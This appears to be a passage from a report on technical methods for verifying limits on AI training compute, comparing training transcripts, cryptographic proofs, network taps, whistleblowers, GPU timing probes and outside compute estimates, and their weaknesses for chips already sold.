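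Checking the transcripts is the weaker part. Repeating all the training would take as much compute as the original run, and small differences in hardware behaviour prevent a rerun of even an honest developer's training from matching exactly. Rerunning random portions takes less compute but can miss a place where someone has joined the records of two different runs. Baker and colleagues list extra tests that would help, such as requiring a random order for the training data, but that test doesn't suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training.

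Cryptographic proofs of training would replace the reruns. The developer would prove that a particular computation led to particular weights, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the data. In 2023 Shavit considered the related cryptographic methods far too inefficient for the largest training runs, and in April 2026 Ansari still placed proof-of-training among the least mature mechanisms. Even an efficient and perfect proof would cover only the run it described, so the developer could prove ten runs honestly and leave out an eleventh.

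### Watching the network, and the people

Network taps could detect undeclared work. Baker and colleagues imagine devices that copy a random sample of the traffic between chips or servers, including the kernels sent to the accelerators. Trusted computers would rerun some of the kernels and check whether the traffic fits the declared program. Baker and colleagues say that working out a whole program from sampled traffic is an unsolved problem. The devices would also have to discard nearly all the traffic or analyse it immediately, because a link carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds.

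Like interlocks, taps are easier to fit between servers than between individual chips, but they reveal less between servers. In either location, the traffic has to be unencrypted or the verifier's equipment needs the keys.

Taps are one of six layers in the plan by Baker and colleagues, who argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. The other five are security features in the chips, external sensors combined with rerunning declared work, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

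The last three depend on people, and training a large model takes many of them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret run, there would be a 95% chance that somebody did, compared with 26% for 30 people. The real chances aren't independent, since a government can choose loyal staff and tell most of them little. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people needed, which would weaken this protection as models became more powerful.

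### Probing a chip that nobody trusts

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for a verifier who trusts neither the chip nor the server it sits in. The verifier sends the chip puzzles and times its answers. A chip that is busy with other work should take longer.

Four kinds of probe have been tested. The first is a search that keeps thousands of parallel threads busy, and the second is a chain of calculations that must run in order. The third multiplies large matrices to occupy the tensor circuits. The fourth checks whether data is in the accelerator's own memory. At the H100 speeds Petrie and Aarne give, reading 80 gigabytes takes about 27 milliseconds from that memory and 625 milliseconds over the connection to the server, so a slow answer suggests that the data was stored outside the accelerator.

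The challenger includes fresh random numbers in each puzzle, so the owner can't prepare the answers in advance. It then compares the chip's average time over many rounds with a threshold. A chip that should take one second per puzzle but averages 1.3 seconds fails.

Monfared and colleagues report that timing and memory delays can reveal meaningful patterns of use. They call the results heuristic indicators and don't claim proof or full resistance to an adversary. The search puzzles also add considerable power use and heat, which is one reason to prefer matrix multiplication.

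A fast answer is evidence only about the moment of the probe, which is the main difficulty in using probes to check a limit on total compute. If the verifier occupied every chip in the 10,000-chip facility for one second each minute, the probes would use up to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in 90 days, more than the treaty draft's ceiling, and leave 98% of the time unexamined. The probes seem better suited to spot checks on chips that are supposed to be idle.

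### Chips already sold

New chips with trusted components will take years to displace the old ones, so a verifier needs a way to deal with the existing stock. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Replacing that many with H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Chips already sold |
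|---|---|---|
| Signed operation counts | The interlock, its enclosure and the local counter | Perhaps, through a new network card |
| Training transcripts | The chip's firmware, tamper inspections and partial reruns | Only if their firmware can enforce logging |
| Cryptographic proofs | The mathematics | In principle, but too slow for large runs |
| Security features in the chip | The chip's maker and design | Only if the existing features are secure enough |
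| Network taps | The taps and the analysis of sampled traffic | Yes, between servers |
| External sensors and reruns | The sensors, a trusted cluster and an estimate of efficiency | Yes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | That somebody will talk, or lie badly | Yes |
| National intelligence | The agencies' reach | Yes |
| Timing and memory probes | The challenger's clock and a model of the chip's speed | Yes |

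The methods that cover old chips are mostly the less precise ones. All except the last two groups, which depend on people, also require the verifier to know where the chips are. Shavit warned that governments might never locate some of the chips already sold, and that those chips set a lower limit on the size of training run that any such system can reliably detect.

### Estimates from outside

Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check reported training compute. Outsiders can make their own estimates, but developers of closed models often don't publish the number of parameters or the amount of training data.

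The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation. Suppose an analyst estimates from news reports and satellite images that a company used 40,000 to 60,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 60 to 120 days at 30–50% utilisation. The total could be anywhere from 6.2 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. The true figure is probably nearer the middle, but the range includes totals well below and well above California's threshold of 10²⁶.

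Long-term trends are clear even if compute estimates are off by a factor of five. For example, O'Gara and colleagues cite estimates that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. But an error of that size matters a great deal for a company whose compute is close to a legal limit. Outsiders also seldom learn how accurate their estimates were, because the developer would have to release the real number.

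These estimates start from a model that is known to exist. To put an upper bound on a developer's total compute, an outsider would have to start from the chips instead and do the same calculation as the inspector of the 10,000-chip facility, but with no certified work to subtract.
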